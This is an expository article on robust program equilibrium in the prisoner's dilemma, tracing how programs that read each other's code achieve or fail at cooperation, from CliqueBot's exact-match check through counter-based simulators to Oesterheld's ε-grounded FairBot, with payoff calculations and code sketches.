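# Robust program equilibrium: how occasional unconditional cooperation stabilises cooperation between programs that read each other's code

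## The prisoner's dilemma played by programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other player's source code as input and outputs an action, and these actions determine the players' payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Most of the research concerns the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two self-interested players ordinarily both defect. If they instead submit programs that can read each other, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

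The first programs that achieved this were fragile. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple program that is more robust. With a small probability it cooperates without looking at the opponent, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result.

Researchers have several real settings in mind. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) discusses software agents that act for users on the Internet, such as eBay's bidding proxies. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) adds companies and other institutions that can read each other's bylaws. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also mentions smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) and language models whose prompts serve as the program. Full access to source code is an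 extreme assumption in most of these settings. LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014) treat it as the limiting case of the fact that agents usually know a little about each other before they interact.

### The dilemma

Two strangers each face the same choice. Each can take 1 for themselves or give the other person 3, and neither cares what the other ends up with. Oesterheld describes the game this way in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Giving is "cooperate" (C) and taking is "defect" (D). The payoffs, with Player 1's first, are:

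| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 4 is the 1 that the defector takes plus the 3 that the cooperator hands over. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns exactly 1 more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Player 2, so both defect and earn 1 each, although both could have earned 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common reading is that the game shows a conflict between individual and group rationality.

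Any payoffs in the same order produce the dilemma, but these particular numbers have a convenient property. Suppose Player 1 cooperates with probability $q$ and Player 2 with probability $r$. Player 1 receives 3 whenever Player 2 cooperates and takes 1 whenever Player 1 defects, so Player 1's expected payoff is

$$3r + (1 - q).$$

In the ordinary game, Player 1 controls $q$ but cannot influence $r$, so the best choice is $q = 0$ whatever $r$ is.

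### The program game

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a compact definition for the two-player case. Each player $i$ picks a program $p_i$ from a set $PROG_i$ of allowed programs. Write $p_1(p_2)$ for the action that $p_1$ outputs when its input is the source code of $p_2$. Player $i$'s payoff is then

$$u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big),$$

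where $u_i$ is the payoff function in the table above. (If the programs randomise, the payoff is the expected value.) A pair $(p_1, p_2)$ is a program equilibrium if, for every alternative $p_1'$ in $PROG_1$,

$$u_1\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big) \;\geq\; u_1\big(p_1'(p_2),\; p_2(p_1')\big),$$

and the corresponding inequality holds for Player 2.

The program $p_1'$ appears twice on the right-hand side. In the ordinary game, a player's deviation leaves the opponent's action unchanged. Here it leaves the opponent's *program* unchanged but changes that program's input, so the output may change too. In the formula for the expected payoff, $r$ therefore depends on which program Player 1 submits.

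Mutual cooperation gives Player 1 a payoff of 3. If Player 1 switches to a program that cooperates with probability $q$, and the opponent's program cooperates with probability $r$ against it, Player 1 gets $3r + 1 - q$. This is more than 3 exactly when $1 - q > 3(1 - r)$. Switching to outright defection ($q = 0$) therefore raises Player 1's payoff unless the opponent's program responds by cutting its probability of cooperation by at least a third.

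The dominance argument still holds for outputs, since each player would prefer their own program to output D whatever the other program outputs. But the players choose only the code, which they submit simultaneously without seeing each other's. Only the programs can read the opposing code, and they do so when they run. A player who wants a different output therefore has to submit different code, which the opponent's program will read.

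The definition puts no limit on how a program uses the text it receives. One of Oesterheld's examples in the interview is a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a" and defects otherwise. Nobody has a reason to submit this program. Other programs run the opponent's code or search for a mathematical proof about what it will output.

The simplest programs ignore their input altogether. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects:

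```
def CooperateBot(opponent_source):
    return C

def DefectBot(opponent_source):
    return D
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the names CooperateBot and DefectBot to distinguish the programs from the actions. If these were the only two programs available, the program game would be the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoff table and the same result.

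When players can submit any program, (DefectBot, DefectBot) is still an equilibrium. Suppose Player 2 submits DefectBot. It outputs D on every input, so $r = 0$ no matter what Player 1 submits, and Player 1's payoff is $1 - q$. This is at most 1, which DefectBot already earns, so no program does better. The equilibrium is weak, because every program that defects against DefectBot also earns 1 against it, including programs that would cooperate with some other opponents.

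(CooperateBot, CooperateBot) is not an equilibrium. CooperateBot always outputs C, so $r = 1$ whatever program it faces, and a player who switches to DefectBot gets 4 instead of 3. A cooperative equilibrium needs programs whose output depends on the opponent's code.

The argument for DefectBot carries over to other base games. If each player submits a program that ignores its input and plays that player's part in any given Nash equilibrium of the base game, no player can gain by deviating, because the other programs won't respond to the change. Source-code access therefore adds equilibria without removing the old ones, and players who could cooperate may still end up in mutual defection.

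### Own code, halting and chance

A program that checks how its opponent behaves against it needs its own source code, because that code is the opponent's input. Most papers give programs this access. Cooper and colleagues assume that programs can always access their own source, and Tennenholtz's small programming language has a built-in term, MY PROGRAM, for the text of the program that uses it.

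The assumption is convenient but not necessary, because a program can reconstruct its own text. It can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, since the copy plus the surrounding instructions would be longer than the copy. Instead, it can consist of a block of instructions followed by a quoted copy of that block. The instructions take the quoted text and write it out twice, once bare and once in quotation marks. The output is the instructions followed by their quoted copy, which is the entire program. Programmers call a program that prints its own source a quine. The block can also hold further instructions, for example to compare the reconstructed text with the opponent's code or pass it to the opponent's program as input. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that this always works. Barasz and colleagues rely on it, along with its counterpart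 in arithmetic, the diagonal lemma, for programs that refer to themselves.

Halting is more of a nuisance. A game needs an action from every player, and a program may run forever. The papers handle this differently:

- Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program stops. For faulty programs that don't determine an action, he assumes a payoff worse than anything in the base game for the player who submitted one, and a payoff better than anything in the base game for everybody else.
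- Oesterheld, in the 2022 note, allows either a guarantee that programs halt or a default action for those that don't, and suggests D as the default.
- Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt against each other, and look for the best response only among programs that do halt.

The choice of default action for programs that never stop can decide the outcome. Suppose two programs each just run the other and copy its answer. Neither ever returns anything. With D as the default, both players defect. If the default were C, both would cooperate, and neither player could profit by submitting DefectBot, since the other program would run it and copy the D. But the cooperation would come entirely from the referee's rule about stuck programs, which is not a very satisfying explanation. Defaults are also hard to apply in practice, because no algorithm can determine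 for every program and input whether the program eventually stops. A real referee would have to impose a time limit instead.

Programs that randomise are usually required to halt with probability 1. This is weaker than requiring them to stop within a fixed time. A program that flips a coin until it gets heads could take any number of flips, but the probability that it never stops is zero.

It helps to treat randomness as an input to the program. Oesterheld's 2022 note models a randomising program as a deterministic one that also receives an infinite string of random bits. To do something with probability 1/8, the program checks whether the first three bits are all 0. Cooper and colleagues do much the same with sequences of random numbers between 0 and 1, where an event of probability $\varepsilon$ occurs when a number falls below $\varepsilon$. They consider two versions of the game, one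 in which each program gets only a private sequence and one in which all programs can also read a shared sequence.

In this model, simulating an opponent's program requires supplying it with random numbers as well as source code. If those numbers differ from the ones used in the actual game, the simulated program may output C when the real one outputs D. A single simulation of a randomising opponent therefore only samples from its distribution of actions, and the result may differ from the opponent's actual move.

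Randomising inside a program is different from randomising over which program to submit. Critch and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz permits programs to randomise but doesn't examine players randomising over programs, whereas in a closely related framework by Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, programs are deterministic and players can randomise when they choose them.

### Where the idea came from

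People tried to justify cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma before the program game existed. Barasz and colleagues trace the idea to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should expect to reach the same decision and therefore cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". It is controversial, since each player must treat the other's choice as tied to their own merely because the two are alike.

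Access to source code replaces that assumption. In the 1980s Ken Binmore suggested modelling players as Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange complete descriptions of themselves, encoded as numbers, before they play. Binmore still dismissed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. But R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each described an algorithm for this setting that always returns an answer, cooperates with itself and never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

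Ariel Rubinstein studied the same setting in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, as did Tennenholtz in the 2004 paper that named program equilibrium. Oesterheld recalls in the Filan interview that people rediscovered or reinvented the idea about three times. Tennenholtz drew on computer architecture, applying to players' strategies John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions to execute and a file that other programs can read. He also proved a general theorem about which payoffs program equilibria can reach. For the prisoner's dilemma, all four authors found essentially the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

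## Cooperation only with exact copies, and why it is fragile

The program that the early authors kept rediscovering takes a few lines. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
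        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Here `my_source` is the program's own text. The comparison is between two strings of characters, and CliqueBot never runs or analyses the opponent's code.

Two copies of CliqueBot form a cooperative equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, both comparisons succeed, both programs output C, and each player earns 3. If Player 1 submits any other text, Player 2's comparison fails and Player 2's program outputs D. Player 1 then earns at most 1, as against DefectBot, which is at least 2 less than by submitting CliqueBot. The same holds for Player 2.

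The argument requires only that the deviating program's text differs from CliqueBot's, whatever that program does. CliqueBot also can't be exploited, meaning that no opponent ever defects while CliqueBot cooperates. It cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and they cooperate too.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz extends the idea to any finite game with any number of players. The players first need a target, which is a strategy (possibly randomised) for each of them. They also need a threat against each player $i$. The worst the others can do to player $i$, if they randomise independently and player $i$ replies as well as possible, is the minimax payoff

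$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ lists the strategies of everyone except $i$. In the prisoner's dilemma $v_i = 1$, since the opponent can defect and the best reply to that earns 1.

Every player submits the same text. It contains the target strategies and, for each player, the strategies with which the others would punish that player. When it runs, the program does the following:

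1. It goes through the other players in order and compares each one's text with its own.
2. At the first difference, it plays its part in punishing that player and stops.
3. If it finds no difference, it plays its part in the target.

Players with identical programs can still have different roles, because Tennenholtz's language has a term for the index of the player who submitted the program. If player $i$ alone deviates, all the others find the same mismatch and hold player $i$ to $v_i$. Player $i$ therefore gains nothing by deviating as long as the target gives player $i$ at least $v_i$.

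This proves one half of a folk theorem: if independently chosen strategies can produce a combination of payoffs that gives every player at least their minimax payoff, then some program equilibrium produces it too. The other half is that program equilibria produce no other combinations. With two players, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each player a randomised strategy that earns at least $v_i$ whatever the opponent does. A player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays that strategy, so no equilibrium gives a player less than $v_i$.

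Folk theorems come from the theory of repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, but programs can punish a deviation in the same round because it is visible in the code before anyone acts.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem allows many equilibria besides mutual cooperation. If the players cooperate with probabilities $q$ and $r$, their payoffs are $3r + 1 - q$ and $3q + 1 - r$. Both payoffs are at least 1 exactly when $q \leq 3r$ and $r \leq 3q$, so any pair of probabilities can occur in equilibrium as long as neither is more than three times the other. In one of these equilibria, Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates a third of the time, for payoffs of 1 and about 3.67. Player 1 can't do better by changing its program, because any change makes Player 2 defect, which gives Player 1 at most 1.

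Two players who want to use the construction therefore have to agree on both the outcome they want and the exact text of the program. If one writes the program for equal cooperation and the other writes the program for the lopsided version, the texts differ and both defect.

### Harmless differences

Even players with the same target will usually write different texts. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions an extra space, and a version with the two branches in reverse order:

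```
def ReversedCliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source != my_source:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

ReversedCliqueBot uses the same idea as CliqueBot, and two copies of it cooperate. But when CliqueBot meets ReversedCliqueBot, each sees code that differs from its own and defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives other examples of differences that prevent cooperation, such as an added comment or one program being written in C++ and the other in Python. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the inventors' own programs would have defected against each other, even with a suitable interpreter to run them, because Howard's was written in BASIC and McAfee's was a formula in the language of recursion theory.

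Cooper and colleagues imagine the variant coming from a different community. Suppose one group has settled on version A and another on version B. The payoffs are:

| | Opponent submits A | Opponent submits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player submits A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Player submits B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two players who use the same version earn 3 each. If their versions differ, they earn 1 each, as they would without access to source code. If a fraction $s$ of a player's possible opponents use the player's version and the rest use other versions, the expected payoff is $3s + (1 - s) = 1 + 2s$. The expected payoff is therefore 2 with two equally common versions and 1.2 with ten.

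The proof above shows that a player can't gain by deviating when the opponent's program is an exact copy. But two people who write their programs separately usually won't end up with exact copies. A Nash equilibrium takes the other player's choice as given and doesn't explain how the players came to make matching choices. So Oesterheld can agree with Tennenholtz that neither player benefits from a different program and still call the equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

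The mismatched pair (A, B) isn't an equilibrium, because either player would gain 2 by switching to the other's version. But if both switch at once, they are still mismatched and each still earns 1.

Players can solve this problem with little trust by talking beforehand. One player can announce a text and ask the other to submit the same one. If the first player then submits DefectBot instead, the second player's CliqueBot sees a different text and defects, so the second player does no worse than under mutual defection. Oesterheld accepts that this sometimes works. The difficulty remains for programs that people write at different times, without contact, and for more complicated purposes than a single prisoner's dilemma, since each extra function is another place for the texts to differ.

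Comparing texts has one technical advantage, which helps explain why it appears so often. If my program's decision depends on yours and yours depends on mine, the definitions can be circular. Checking whether the two texts match avoids this. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes the same trade-off in a related setting where players also have private information. Its folk theorems, like a 2013 paper by Françoise Forges, avoid circularity by conditioning on exactly which device (a rule that makes a player's decisions) the others use. This rules out robust cooperation with different devices that would have made the same decisions.

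### Looser comparisons

An obvious repair is to give each program a list of acceptable opponents, limited to programs that would cooperate in return. LaVictoire and colleagues find this brittle, since the programmers of any two cooperating programs still have to anticipate each other. The list also has to use patterns or some other shorthand, because two programs can't each contain the other's full text without each being longer than the other.

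A pattern can cover infinitely many programs. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* develops this idea using the theory of computable functions and the same payoffs as here. Each program has a family of descendants, for example all the programs that result from adding redundant instructions to it. Two programs are "kin" if they have a common ancestor. A computer can always check this, because programs correspond to numbers and an ancestor's number is never larger than a descendant's, so there are only finitely many candidates. Nakayama proves that some program cooperates with all its kin and no other program. Its kin follow the same rule, so they all cooperate with one another and defect against all other programs. As with CliqueBot, an outsider earns at most 1 against any of them.

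This solves the padding problem, but two families with different ancestors still defect against each other. A program can't avoid this by accepting every program that behaves in the right way, whatever its ancestry. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program text, whether the program has a given property of input-output behaviour, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every program, whether it behaves like CliqueBot. *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (Nakayama, 2000) had already shown the same for whether a program recognises its kin. A program can still recognise *some* of the opponents it would want to cooperate with, and Nakayama regards cooperation limited to kin as a natural result rather than a defect, but it doesn't much help two strangers who have never agreed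 on an ancestor.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, respond to the same obstacle by simplifying the programs. Each player submits a decision tree with a condition attached to every action. Conditions can refer to what the other player does, even at the same moment, so a player can submit "cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates". An outcome is "coherent" if it meets the condition attached to every action in it. The wording of a condition no longer matters, because replacing "the opponent cooperates" with "it is not the case that the opponent doesn't cooperate" leaves the coherent outcomes unchanged.

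If both players submit that conditional rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent, because in each case the players' actions match. The rules don't determine which one happens. Other pairs of rules have no coherent outcome. For example, if Player 1 cooperates if and only if Player 2 does, while Player 2 cooperates if and only if Player 1 defects, the two actions would have to both match and differ. Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is quick, but deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

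LaVictoire and colleagues object that an approach with several solutions or none doesn't amount to an algorithm. Van der Hoek and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection and answered that Nash equilibrium is still an appropriate concept even though ordinary games can have several equilibria, or none in pure strategies. That is a fair defence of coherence as a way to analyse conditional commitments, but a weaker defence of it as a way to play the game, because whoever runs the programs needs one action from each of them. Van der Hoek and colleagues also prove that the outcome is unique if no decision depends, directly or through others, on itself. But two players in a one-shot game who each want to condition on the other need that circular dependence, so the result doesn't cover them.

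### Checks that a defector can pass

A cruder way to loosen the comparison is to look for a chosen string. A program might cooperate with any opponent whose code contains the words "I will cooperate", and contain those words itself. Oesterheld and Filan both remember tournament entries that worked roughly like this. Two copies of such a program do cooperate. But a player can submit this instead:

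```
def Impostor(opponent_source):
    # I will cooperate
    return D
```

The words are in a comment, which has no effect when the program runs. The check succeeds, so the checking program cooperates and earns 0, while Impostor earns 4. Two copies of the string-checking program are therefore not an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is safe from this because it checks the complete text of a program, and only the complete text determines what the program does. In general, a check on the text protects a player only if every program that passes it cooperates with the player's own program. The single text that CliqueBot accepts meets this requirement, and so do Nakayama's families. Requiring longer or more obscure strings doesn't help, since the opponent can copy any string into a place where it has no effect.

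The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a more serious attempt, which examines what the opponent's code could do. The aim is to cooperate with "nice" programs, meaning programs that won't exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate. The test edits the opponent's source, replacing each call that runs the testing program with the answer C. The opponent passes if the edited program can no longer return D. The ε-grounded FairBot would pass, because it defects only after seeing a defection. To stop opponents from disguising these calls, the rules of the game would have to forbid certain ways of writing code. The test also fails in self-play. The testing program inspects its opponent without running it, so its own code contains no call to replace. The analysis therefore comes back unresolved, and two copies defect against each other.

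### What "robust" means

Most researchers after Tennenholtz wanted equilibria that survive such harmless differences, which they call robust equilibria. Critch uses "robust cooperation" for programs that are never exploited and reach mutual cooperation with a variety of opponents, so the opponents have no incentive to deviate. Cooper and colleagues emphasise that two programs that act the same should be treated the same. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines whether robust programs of very different designs cooperate with one another. These ideas overlap, but a program can do well on one and badly on another.

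The weakest requirement is that differences in syntax, such as spaces, comments and the order of the branches, shouldn't matter. A stronger requirement is that only the opponent's behaviour should matter.

CliqueBot also doesn't tolerate small deviations in behaviour. Oesterheld's example is an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. By occasionally defecting, the opponent gains 0.05 and the other player loses 0.15. Under the payoff formula, the other player can cancel that gain by cutting its own probability of cooperation by one sixtieth, or about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces the opponent's payoff by 0.05. CliqueBot cuts it by 100 points. Any cut of at least one sixtieth removes the incentive to deviate in this way, so the equilibrium condition alone doesn't determine the right response, and Oesterheld thinks the answer probably depends a lot on the game.

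Finally, a robust program shouldn't lose much to a defector. A program that cooperates with probability $\delta$ against DefectBot earns $1 - \delta$ and gives DefectBot $1 + 3\delta$. CliqueBot always defects against DefectBot, so $\delta = 0$ and it loses nothing.

Oesterheld acknowledges in the 2026 interview that "robust program equilibrium" is not a formally defined solution concept like Nash equilibrium or trembling-hand equilibrium. A game theorist who visited the poster for Oesterheld's paper with Cooper and Conitzer found this strange.

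Trembling-hand equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, does not rule out cooperation between two copies of CliqueBot. It requires each player's strategy to remain a best response when the other players sometimes choose other strategies by mistake, for some pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink towards zero. Suppose the opponent intends to submit CliqueBot but submits another program with probability $\eta$. A player who submits CliqueBot earns 3 if there is no mistake and at least 1 if there is, for an average of at least $3 - 2\eta$. A player who submits any other program earns at most 1 without a mistake and at most 4 with one, for an average of at most $1 + 3\eta$. CliqueBot is therefore the best choice whenever $\eta < 2/5$, and the definition only requires this as $\eta$ shrinks towards zero.

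Selten's formal concept is about whether a player should stick to a strategy when others may slip, while people who call CliqueBot fragile are worried about what happens to both players after a slip. A stray space in one program lowers their payoffs from 3 each to 1 each.

Filan raised a difficulty with the behavioural requirement, although it looks easier to make precise. CliqueBot and ReversedCliqueBot behave differently. Given CliqueBot's text, CliqueBot outputs C and ReversedCliqueBot outputs D, and given ReversedCliqueBot's text, their outputs are swapped. CliqueBot can therefore cooperate with one and defect against the other without breaking a rule that programs with the same behaviour deserve the same treatment.

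CliqueBot does violate the behavioural criterion in another case, which follows from a construction of Nakayama's. A program can store CliqueBot's text as a fixed string and cooperate if and only if the opponent's code equals that string. This program gives the same output as CliqueBot on every possible input, but CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy and defects against this program because its text is different. The program cooperates with CliqueBot, so it earns 0 and CliqueBot earns 4. The criterion therefore excludes CliqueBot, but it does not cover the usual complaint, which is about the reversed branches.

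Filan suggested repairing the criterion recursively, by starting with some simple program that counts as impartial and judging other programs by how they act towards those already accepted. Oesterheld replied that the paper with Cooper and Conitzer has a recursive definition partly aimed at such problems, but that choosing the exact definition is complicated. If the starting set is CooperateBot and DefectBot, the repaired criterion does treat CliqueBot and ReversedCliqueBot the same, because both defect against every program in the set. But DefectBot also defects against both programs in the set, so the criterion can't distinguish CliqueBot from DefectBot either.

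## Simulating the opponent, with a small chance of cooperating unconditionally

Instead of comparing texts, a program can run the opponent's code and respond to the action that comes out. The simplest program of this kind is naive FairBot:

```
def NaiveFairBot(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

Here `run(p, x)` executes the program `p` on the input `x`. Naive FairBot gives its own source code to the opponent's program and outputs the action that program returns. Spaces, comments and the order of the branches matter only if they change that action.

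### Why two naive FairBots never finish

Suppose Player 2 submits naive FairBot, and Player 1 submits some other program that cooperates against it with probability $q$. Naive FairBot copies the result of one run, so it cooperates with probability $q$ too. Player 1's expected payoff is

$$3q + (1 - q) = 1 + 2q,$$

which is highest when $q = 1$. CooperateBot earns 3 against naive FairBot and DefectBot earns 1.

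In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that this would be enough if the players moved one after the other. Player 2 could submit naive FairBot first, which would give Player 1 a good reason to cooperate. But in a program game they submit at the same time, and naive FairBot isn't a best response to CooperateBot, because it earns only 3 against it while DefectBot earns 4. Both players need an opponent that makes defecting worse than cooperating, so the natural thing to try is having both submit naive FairBot.

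That match never ends. Player 1's program runs Player 2's program on Player 1's source. Player 2's program then runs Player 1's program on Player 2's source. This second call has the same program and input as the one that began the match, so the cycle repeats.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the two programs, as with the conditional rules of van der Hoek and colleagues, so a faster computer wouldn't help. A repair has to stop the recursion and also determine which outcome the programs reach.

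### A counter that the opponent can read

An obvious repair is to put a counter in the program and lower it by one at each simulation:

```
def CounterBot(opponent_source):
    counter = 3
    if counter == 0:
        return C
    return run(opponent_source, my_source_with_counter_minus_1)
```

When two copies of this program meet, each lowers its own counter whenever it runs the other. The seventh call in the chain has a counter of 0 and returns C, and every earlier call copies that answer. Versions with different starting counters also cooperate with each other, so the program tolerates harmless differences better than CliqueBot does.

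It isn't an equilibrium, though, because the counter is part of the text that the opponent receives. A player can submit this program against it:

```
def CounterReader(opponent_source):
    if counter_in(opponent_source) == 3:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

CounterBot runs CounterReader on a version of itself with a counter of 2. The simulation returns C, so CounterBot cooperates. In the actual game, the counter in CounterReader's input is 3, so CounterReader defects and earns 4, while CounterBot earns 0. Starting from 1,000 instead of 3 doesn't help, because the opponent can just as easily check for 1,000.

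*A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers the shallowest case, a program that runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. Another program can exploit it without looking for a number, by calling its own opponent with an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and still answers C, while a program that tries to use the input crashes. The exploiting program copies the answer if there is one and defects after a crash, so it cooperates in the test and defects in the real game. The post concludes that patching against this trick is useless, since an opponent can always tell a test against a naive program from the real game by checking which program it faces.

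A player can make the counter harder to exploit by choosing it at random before submitting the program. In the interview, Oesterheld describes a scheme like this that uses a sequence of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and each later program tests the opponent against the one before it.

Suppose Player 2 picks a counter from 1 to 10, all equally likely. If Player 1's program defects only against a counter of 4, it gains 1 when Player 2 has picked 4. But it loses 3 when Player 2 has picked 5, because Player 2's program then tests it against a counter of 4 and defects in response. Player 1 can profitably defect only against a counter of 10, which no program on the ladder uses in a simulation. The highest counter always has this weakness, so the ladder would have to be infinite.

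### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld's program makes the random choice while it runs, and it has no counter:

```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    if random() < ε:
        return C
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

`random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. With probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it does what naive FairBot does.

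Take a match between two copies with ε = 0.1. To find Player 1's action, the referee runs Player 1's program, and the calls might go like this:

| Call | Program that runs | Number drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1's | 0.62 | It runs Player 2's program |
| 2 | Player 2's | 0.35 | It runs Player 1's program |
| 3 | Player 1's | 0.81 | It runs Player 2's program |
| 4 | Player 2's | 0.04 | It returns C |

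The fourth draw is below 0.1, so call 4 returns C to call 3. Calls 3, 2 and 1 each copy the C they receive, so Player 1's action is C.

The referee still has to run Player 2's program to find Player 2's action. This starts a separate chain with its own random numbers. If the first draw is 0.07, Player 2's program cooperates without running Player 1's code. The two chains usually have different lengths, but both end in C.

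Each simulation needs fresh random numbers. If the first call drew 0.62 and every later call reused that number, no call would cooperate unconditionally and the recursion would never stop. In the model that treats randomness as an input, a program must therefore pass on random numbers it hasn't yet used.

### Why self-play halts and ends in cooperation

When two copies play each other, a chain goes beyond $n$ calls only if all of the first $n$ draws are at least ε. The draws are independent, so

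$$P(\text{more than } n \text{ calls}) = (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

For any positive ε, the probability that a chain goes beyond $n$ calls shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, about 35% of chains go beyond 10 calls, about 0.5% go beyond 50, and fewer than 3 in 100,000 go beyond 100. The match needs two chains to end, one for each player's action, and both end with probability 1.

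Two copies of the program cooperate with probability 1. The last call in the chain returns C because of the unconditional clause, and every earlier call copies the result of the call after it. The unconditional clause therefore doesn't lower either copy's payoff in self-play.

The halting proof depends on each call starting at most one further call. Suppose an opponent wants to be careful and always runs ε-grounded FairBot twice, for example to compare the two answers. Let $h$ be the probability that a run of ε-grounded FairBot against this opponent halts. It either draws a number below ε and stops, or it runs the opponent, and then both of the opponent's simulations have to halt. So

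$$h = \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon)h^2.$$

For ε below 1/2, the halting probability is the smaller solution, $h = \varepsilon/(1 - \varepsilon)$. With ε = 0.1, h is 1/9, so ε-grounded FairBot never halts in about 89% of matches against this opponent. Cooper and colleagues discuss the same growth in the number of calls as an obstacle to simulating several opponents.

The program also can't finish simulating an opponent that runs for ever for some other reason. A time limit would prevent this but can cause unnecessary defection. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of BudgetBot, which allows one second to simulate its opponent, copies the answer if it arrives in time and defects if it doesn't. BudgetBot can cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, but it defects whenever the chain of simulations happens to take too long.

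### The choice of unconditional action

The proof that the chain halts works whichever action the program takes unconditionally. If the first branch returned D, the recursion would still stop, but the programs would copy D and both players would defect. The copying rule treats C and D alike, so the unconditional action alone determines which of naive FairBot's two possible outcomes occurs.

The probabilities lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the two players use possibly different values $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and let $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities that Player 1's and Player 2's programs cooperate. Then

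$$q = \varepsilon_1 + (1 - \varepsilon_1)r, \qquad r = \varepsilon_2 + (1 - \varepsilon_2)q.$$

It's easier to work with the probabilities of defection:

$$1 - q = (1 - \varepsilon_1)(1 - r), \qquad 1 - r = (1 - \varepsilon_2)(1 - q).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$1 - q = (1 - \varepsilon_1)(1 - \varepsilon_2)(1 - q).$$

If either ε is positive, the factor in front of $(1 - q)$ on the right is less than 1, so the equation holds only if $q = 1$. It follows in the same way that $r = 1$. If both ε values are zero, the programs are two naive FairBots, and any $q$ satisfies the equation.

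So only one of the players needs a positive ε. In a match between naive FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot, every second call in the chain has a chance of stopping it, which is enough. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld states the equilibrium result for cases where both players' values of ε lie between 0 and 2/3 and at least one is above 0.

Still, a player can't safely rely on the opponent to include the clause. Naive FairBot has the advantage of never cooperating with DefectBot, whereas ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability ε. A player who was certain that the opponent's program included the clause could omit it from their own without losing anything. But if both players omit it for this reason, neither program halts, and each player earns 1 because defection is the default.

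If one player's program unconditionally cooperates with probability 0.1 and the other's unconditionally defects with probability 0.1, the match halts, but the result depends on which clause stops the chain of simulations. Each program then cooperates about half the time, and the players earn about 2 each, which is better than mutual defection but well short of the 3 they would each earn from mutual cooperation.

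### The same input in the simulation and in the game

The counter failed because the simulated opponent and the real one received different inputs. The ε-grounded FairBot always passes on its own source code unchanged, so the opponent's program receives the same input in the actual game and at every level of simulation.

Let $q$ be the probability that the opponent's program outputs C when its input is the source of ε-grounded FairBot. The simulation runs the same program on the same input with fresh random numbers, so its chance of outputting C is also $q$. Hence ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability

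$$r = \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon)q.$$

This holds for any opponent that halts, however complicated its code, provided it can't tell the simulation from the real game (by reading a clock, for example). CounterReader's trick of cooperating in the test and defecting in the game fails here because it receives the same input in both.

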